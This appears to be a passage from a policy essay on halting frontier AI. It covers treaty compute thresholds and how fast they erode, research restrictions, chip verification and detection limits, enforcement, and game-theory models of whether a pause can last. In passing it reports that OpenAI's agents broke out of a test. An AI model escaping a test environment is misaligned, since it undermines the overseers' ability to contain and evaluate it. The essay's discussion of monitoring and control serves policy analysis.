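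The treaty's upper threshold is a tenth of the level in Sanders's bill and a hundredth of the level in S. 2938. Scher and colleagues set it this low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they would rather lose some useful AI to a limit that is too low than risk losing everything to one that is too high. They also expect training methods to improve before any treaty takes effect, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would then be more capable, perhaps much more, than one trained with the same amount in 2025.

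A limit on training works only if nobody has yet trained a dangerous model. Once one exists, governments must also control who runs it, which takes much more intrusive measures. The same applies to a model that could automate AI research, since it might find ways around the limit on hardware.

### How quickly the limit would erode

The weakness of any limit on computation is that researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls threefold each year. If an ability takes *C*₀ FLOP today, then after *t* years it will take

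*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / 3^*t*

An ability that needs 10^24 FLOP at the start will need only 10^22 when 3^*t* = 100, which gives

*t* = ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years

Once a training run of 10^24 FLOP could produce a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today, anyone could train such a model without asking permission. The prohibition would weaken at the same rate as the required compute fell.

| Years after the start | FLOP needed for an ability that took 10^24 at the start | What a run of 10^24 FLOP can match, in FLOP at the start |
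|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 8.1 × 10^25 |
| 4.2 | 10^22 | 10^26 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 2.4 × 10^26 |

At this rate, a limit of 10^24 FLOP gives about 4.2 more years than a limit of 10^26 and about 2.1 more than a limit of 10^25.

Governments could lower both thresholds each year to keep up, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller computers. A powerful gaming card can do perhaps 3 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold each year, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take no more than that in a little over five years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

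The trend is also an average, and progress sometimes comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Another jump of that size on the treaty's first day would reduce the 4.2 years to about 2.4. Approaches to AI that do not use today's methods might need so much less computing that a limit on FLOP would barely restrain them.

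The 4.2-year figure depends on the assumed threefold yearly improvement, so it should not be treated as a forecast. The same erosion would take 6.6 years if the yearly improvement were twofold, and two years if it were tenfold. The threefold estimate comes from a period when companies ran ever larger experiments, and researchers who could no longer run them might make slower progress. But AI systems now help with the research, which could speed it up.

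### Restricting research as well

A limit on computation alone would therefore probably fail within a decade, and Scher and colleagues conclude that governments would also have to prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. This is relinquishment in Joy's original sense, since it would limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" and say they take no pleasure in proposing them.

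They want the restrictions to be narrow. They estimate that only thousands, or perhaps tens of thousands, of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research, so governments would not have to watch very many. Developers could still make AI for particular purposes, such as self-driving cars, and train medium-sized models with methods from an approved list. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method in one of those training runs, it would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

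The history of the transformer shows how hard it would be to keep the restrictions narrow. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation. Officials applying the treaty might have seen a safe, specialised project, and the researchers could hardly have known what it would lead to. Officials would have to either allow such discoveries or restrict much more of computer science than the treaty is meant to cover.

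The treaty would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues suggest several exit conditions:

- researchers have spent years successfully solving problems of alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals its developers intend;
- experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence;
- governments have strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous AI;
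- a cautious development project exists under worldwide monitoring.

World leaders could add other conditions, such as a plan for mass unemployment. These conditions are stricter than those in the Statement on Superintelligence but easier to apply, because outsiders could at least examine a research record. They don't include public consent, which the statement requires. Under the treaty, an executive council initially made up of only the United States and China would make the decisions.

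### Halt or rollback

Some models had already passed the proposed limit when it was published. According to the proposal, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, from August 2025, took about 5 × 10^24. Outside researchers estimate that GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2 × 10^25, or twenty times the limit. The leading companies do not publish figures for their 2026 models, but those models almost certainly took far more than GPT-4.

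The treaty would still be a halt for people who use AI, since they could keep the models they have, but it would be a rollback for developers, who could not train a new model on the scale of those now in use. On the threefold trend, developers could have matched DeepSeek-R1 with 10^24 FLOP by about the spring of 2026. If the treaty took effect now, the best new general-purpose models would be slightly better than R1 and well behind the leaders. If one of those leaders took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, developers would need more than five and a half years to match it within the limit, even if research continued freely, and the ban on research is meant to prevent them from ever doing so. People would therefore depend on existing models, whose knowledge would become steadily more out of date.

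Sanders and Casar's bill would go further by having the new department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous abilities from other systems. If officials decided that an existing model met the definition, its owner would have to give it up, and people would lose a model they already used.

The treaty's larger problem is that it assumes today's models are safe to keep. Scher and colleagues believed the plan would have been sufficient in 2025 but warned that advances in AI could weaken it. Since then, Anthropic has held back a model because it was so good at cyberattacks, and OpenAI's agents have broken out of a test. Neither event shows that existing models could cause a catastrophe, but if one could, banning larger models would not be enough. Governments would need the controls on running AI that Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid.

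### Whether the line is arbitrary, premature or too costly

Critics can fairly call 10^24 arbitrary. Models do not change in any special way at that threshold, and its proponents admit that nobody knows where the danger begins. A limit on training also misses any ability a model gains afterward if its owner lets it use more computing on each answer. On the four tests of a good line, a computing threshold does well at being observable and poorly at staying meaningful. It separates dangerous models from useful ones only roughly, since a large model for weather or proteins might be harmless. Powers of ten are at least conspicuous enough for negotiators to settle on, although three of them already have supporters.

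An arbitrary line can still be useful, as the voting age is, if everyone knows where it is and it comes before the danger. A less arbitrary line may be the point at which AI systems carry out AI research without people directing them. The British draft would make it a crime to pursue this, and treats research as automated if no person has approved its aims and methods before each important stage. Kaplan, whose company would have to obey such a rule, writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Scher and colleagues also want to stop before AI can automate the research. Unlike the 10^24 threshold, this line is based on the feared process itself. But it is very hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has crossed it, because the company could have an employee approve everything without reading it.

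Some people call a ban premature because they doubt that superintelligence is possible. In January 2026 a speaker in the House of Lords called it "the subject of ongoing debate regarding its definition and whether it is achievable" (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). LeCun's comparison with banning jet engines in 1920 makes a similar point. If superintelligence is impossible, a ban on the finished system does no harm, because it forbids something that would never have existed. The objection is much stronger against a limit on computation, which would immediately stop useful models whether or not superintelligence is possible.

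Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, so a government that waited for clear signs might act too late. This is a good argument for stopping early, but not for stopping at 10^24 instead of 10^25. Their choice of the lower figure depends on how much they fear a mistake and how little they expect people to lose from a stricter limit.

Those losses could be large. The authors accept that their treaty would give up beneficial AI, hurt the technology industry and financial markets, and end the American lead. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and anyone who agrees with him will see losing that lead as reason enough to reject the treaty. A pause by the United States alone would be especially hard to justify against these losses, because Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that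 it might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Even the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group that takes the danger seriously, wanted "a more measured approach" than the Sanders bill, while praising its aims.

The case for accepting these drawbacks depends on a high estimate of the danger. Scher and colleagues argue that no other industry would accept a 10% chance of killing everyone. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents gave a lower figure, but even a 1% chance would be far higher than regulators allow for nuclear power stations. These answers are guesses about a technology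 that does not exist, and more surveys won't make them much more reliable.

The length of the halt depends on whether safety research can succeed without stronger models, which is also disputed. Some companies hope that AI systems will soon do much of the work on alignment. If they are right, a halt at 10^24 FLOP would take away the best tool for meeting the conditions for ending it, and the world might wait for decades and learn little. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may not be clever enough to solve the problem, and that systems that are may already be too dangerous to trust. They would rather have people do the work slowly, and they admit that a five-year pause might not be long enough.

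## How a halt on AI would be verified and enforced

When governments limit AI, someone has to check that developers comply. The simplest halt is one that a single party imposes on itself, because a company that stops voluntarily needs no inspectors.

### Restraint by one party

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a halt of this kind. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to his reasons, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted time to guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve its alignment, and no security incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading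 American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The delay will probably have much less effect on when dangerous AI arrives, because Anthropic put off one training run but carried on with the rest of its research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, cites a model from the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group. In that model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

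Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into stronger ones. Lifland thinks this could matter more. Continuing the waits while AI takes over AI research might delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During each wait, researchers would work with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Even a 60-day wait would gain only about four months, while Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

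Amodei calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the two countries would probably have to slow down together. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed that July by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone down.

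A leader can pause for longer than the size of its lead suggests. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader. When the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as it closes the gap. If its own research goes at a constant speed, it catches up after *T* months, where

*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)

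Here *G* is the gap in capability, *δ* is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and *a* is the speed of the follower's own research. A follower that is six months behind and gets about four-fifths of its progress from copying would need 12 months to catch up. After that, the leader must resume development or lose its lead.

In Gan's illustrative scenario, a race between two countries carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. If the leader alone pauses for a year to do safety research, the risk falls to 29%. A joint one-year pause lowers it only slightly more, to 27%, but the countries can sustain a joint pause for longer, and a two-year pause lowers the risk to 7%. These results assume that the first country to finish developing its AI also ends the danger from the other country's AI. Without that assumption, the risk is 94% with the leader's pause and 79% with the two-year joint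 pause.

### Finding the chips that already exist

Scher and colleagues propose a joint halt. Much of their draft agreement covers verification, because the United States and China do not trust each other. They expect that if only those two countries stopped, another would catch up within a couple of years, so they want nearly every country to join. Most of the checks concern hardware, because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can track much more easily than ideas.

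Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each government would have to find every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. It would register them with a new international technical body and put them in facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. Scher and colleagues calculate that this many chips, running efficiently, would take about a week to reach the draft's lower training threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the upper one of 10^24. A developer with only unregistered chips would therefore need an impractically long time to exceed the upper threshold.

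Owners could keep their AI chips. Large data centres could stay in place under private ownership, with inspectors on site. The owner of a smaller group of chips might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments would update their chip registers at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved AI chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors had certified its destruction.

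Some other plans would monitor only new chips, which will soon outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total. They don't think voluntary declarations would be enough either, because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips. Officials would therefore check declarations against sales records, electricity use and intelligence reports, interview technicians, and protect whistleblowers.

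Scher and colleagues say that sites with 100,000 chips are hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think that sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They chose a limit of 16 chips partly because a lower one would be even harder to enforce. Governments could instead register sites in stages, starting with those above 100,000 chips in the first ten days, then those above 10,000 in the next thirty. This would better match what inspectors can do, but it would also give cheats more time to hide smaller sites.

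### Controlling new chips

New chips are easier to control because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Under the draft, inspectors would track each chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and any factory where they could not do this would have to stop production.

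China's growing chip industry makes this harder, though Scher and colleagues still think it quite feasible. Most of the chips come from Taiwan, so its disputed status is another difficulty. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear power, under which Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

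Members could normally sell chips to each other but not to outsiders, which would give countries a reason to join. Sales of chip-making equipment, even between members, would need the executive council's unanimous consent. The rule is stricter for equipment because a country might join, build up its industry and then leave, and a factory can produce chips for many years, while most AI chips are in use for only a few. The council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.

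### Checking what the chips are doing

The draft allows people to run existing models but not to train larger ones. Both activities use the same hardware, so inspectors need to know what the chips are computing as well as where they are. At first inspectors would work inside the data centres, using tamper-proof cameras and instruments that measure electricity, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors could rerun some of the work to see whether the results matched. They could also limit how fast chips exchange data, to make forbidden training easier to distinguish from permitted use. If they still could not be sure, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

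The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. An unbroken seal is good evidence that nobody has removed any uranium, but inspectors enforcing a halt on AI would need to know what chips are computing, which a camera can't show. Devices built into the chips could eventually report or restrict how they are used, which would reduce the need for inspectors. Scher and colleagues expect it to take another two to five years to develop versions secure enough to resist a government.

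### Answering a violation

The draft treats any unapproved AI development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove what the developer intended. Members would start with diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, they could take other steps to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. Scher and colleagues compare these steps to past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements. Keeping chips at known sites would also make them easier for other countries to disable, and a government that expected to lose its data centres would have less reason to cheat.

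These measures would probably work better against a small country than against the United States or China. The executive council has to approve surprise inspections and acts only by consensus, so on a literal reading either country could block an inspection of itself, much as the Soviet Union could have used its veto under the biological weapons treaty. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries gather their own intelligence. If one caught the other cheating, its most credible response might be to resume its own development.

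Enforcers might have to respond quickly to breakout, meaning a country's return to forbidden development to gain a lead, because the country would already have its chips. If the agreement had required governments to dismantle the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, it might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues propose keeping the hardware so that people can go on using existing AI, and accept that this leaves less time to stop a country that breaks the agreement.

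### The charge of authoritarianism

A government that knows where every large computer is, reads developers' training code and keeps track of researchers could abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues accept this but argue that the present course is far more dangerous. If a private company built an obedient superintelligence, they write, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, and others would have few ways to remove them. A halt would give societies time to build institutions that could govern one. They also point out that the American government already inspects nuclear plants, controls sensitive exports and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They propose defining the new powers narrowly, making their use transparent and sharing control among several countries.

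The comparison with the present course is convincing only to people who think that superintelligence is near and that nobody will regulate the companies properly before it arrives. Someone who expects it in fifty years would be accepting new government powers now to prevent a distant danger.

A better defence is that the monitoring would be small in scale. Inspectors would work in data centres and officials would interview at most tens of thousands of specialists, whereas Bostrom imagined a camera on every citizen. But this defence holds only while dangerous AI requires large computers.

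### The chips nobody has found

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for controlling AI hardware and divided that control into three tasks. They asked what would happen to each task as better AI methods reduced the number of chips a cheater needed.

| Task | Main methods | Last resort | As a cheat needs fewer chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor known chips | Inspectors, cameras and instruments at registered sites | Cut off the power | Costs more, but still works |
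| Control new chips | Follow each chip from the factory | Stop production | Still works while few factories can make AI chips |
| Find hidden chips | Satellites, electricity records, sales records and informants | None | Fails first |

Officials can switch off chips they have located and stop production at factories they control, but they can do nothing about chips they have not found. Yet Koopmanschap and Barten found that the eight proposals paid more attention to monitoring known chips than to finding hidden ones.

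Satellites reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run the equivalent of roughly 10,000 H100 chips. In the test behind this figure, image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The draft agreement requires governments to register any site with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, so a site could reach about 625 times that threshold before satellites would reliably find it.

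A site drawing well below 10 megawatts could still break the agreement, because a thousand H100s would reach the draft's upper limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three weeks. Scher and colleagues do not expect a model trained with that much computation to be dangerous with current methods. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 10,000 H100s nearly eight months, which gives inspectors longer to find the site. Inspectors will have less time as the computation needed to train a dangerous model falls.

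Other evidence can narrow the search. The research group Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It has located the buildings that house only about 15% of the total, but it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining chips, which might leave about a million unaccounted for. Small sites use less electricity and employ fewer people, so they leave fewer records and have fewer potential whistleblowers.

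These estimates assume that nobody is hiding a site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a government tries to hide one, inspectors cannot entirely rule out a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

The figure of 10,000 comes from a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may do much better. If the controls on new chips worked, nobody could add to the hidden stock, so inspectors would have to search thoroughly only once, at the start. Companies usually replace AI chips after a few years, though a secret project could keep old ones running for longer. Hidden chips would therefore become less of a threat over time, unless better methods let people do more with each one. That possibility is another reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as hardware.

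### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Gan's model suggests that a pause could become less stable even if inspectors did their work as well as on the first day. The argument has five steps:

1. A leader and a follower both stop developing more capable AI, and the gap between them stays the same.
2. Both go on acquiring chips, so their computing power keeps growing. Gan assumes that it doubles every six months.
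3. The later the follower secretly resumes, the more computing power it has and the sooner it catches up with the leader, which is still paused.
4. The leader therefore has less time to discover the breach and respond, so it needs more intensive monitoring to deter one.
5. Monitoring costs money. Eventually the amount needed costs more than the countries gain from the pause, and they would rather race.

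Gan gives an example with invented values. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond in time. Let *m* be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a cheat, and let *w* be the number of months in which a response would still help. The chance that a cheat escapes detection for all that time is e^(−*mw*). A country will comply if

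2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*))

The right side is what a cheat can expect on average, since a cheat who is caught ends up in a race. The condition holds if *m* is at least 0.383/*w*, so halving the response time doubles the monitoring needed.

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m*. Pausing is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept a reduction of more than 1.5. This limits *m* to 1.5/27, or about 0.056. A country can meet both conditions only if *w* is at least 6.9 months.

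| Months into the pause | Time to respond, in months | Monitoring needed, *m* | Cost to each country | Value of pausing after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The value of pausing falls below 1.0, the value of racing, at month 18.9. If the leader needed two months to restart its own programme after discovering a breach, pausing would become worth less than racing at month 10.9.

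How long cooperation can last depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. At half the cost, the countries could sustain cooperation until month 31.8. After that, the example's three-year pause would end before a cheat could catch up, so Gan's calculation no longer applies. At double the cost, the countries would need almost 14 months to respond but would have only 12 even at the start, so they could never agree to pause.

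An agreement that deters cheating in this model could still fail badly if somebody cheated anyway. A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating at the start, but it would let about two attempts in three succeed. On the same figures, a 90% chance would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it would be willing to pay.

### Plan A's five-year pause

The AI Futures Project wants a much longer pause. In Plan A, the scenario in its *AI 2040*, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029. In Gan's summary, they pause in 2035, when AI matches the top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country declares its computing power, inspectors count the chips, and developers train models only in audited data centres. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe the plan in an announcement of the same name as a recommendation, not a prediction. In their scenario,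 superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the agreement.

Five years is more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. Halving the cost of monitoring would not be enough to make it last that long. The countries could then cope with a response time as short as about three and a half months, but if the trend in Gan's figures continued, the response time would shrink to that after roughly three years.

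These dates depend heavily on Gan's assumptions, and Gan does not offer them as forecasts. One assumption is that a follower who cheats gains something valuable just by overtaking the leader for a while. In the example, even if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader did nothing for three years, the leader would still be first to reach AI that surpasses human experts. If getting there first were all that mattered, the follower would have little to gain from cheating.

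The model also assumes that the follower is clearly behind. If the follower were six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would be possible at the baseline cost. Plan A could therefore make an agreement harder, because it would publish all AI research and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. But open research might also make secret work easier to notice, which would reduce the cost of monitoring.

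Gan's values for pausing and racing imply milder dangers than those in the scenario behind the model. With that scenario's risks, a race is so deadly that the leader would at first rather tolerate cheating than join one. The leader's threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement can then hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. A promise by both countries to do equal amounts of safety research makes the pause more valuable, which in the main example extends cooperation from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

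In Gan's analysis, a cheat who is caught faces no punishment except a return to the race. Plan A also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", under which each side could destroy the other's computing power. If the threat were credible and would leave a caught cheat with nothing instead of 1.0, the halt in the main example would hold until about month 30.

Plan A's pause also begins later than Gan's, when AI equals the best human experts rather than when it can automate the work of machine-learning engineers. A secret project during Plan A's pause would therefore start from far more capable systems and might need much less time to do something irreversible.

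Of these assumptions, the growth of computing power is the one negotiators could influence most. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, cooperation would last only until month 10.9. If it stopped growing, the response time would not shrink. The limit on chip production in Scher and colleagues' draft could therefore do more to sustain a long pause than extra inspectors, although it would leave people with fewer chips for running the AI they already use.
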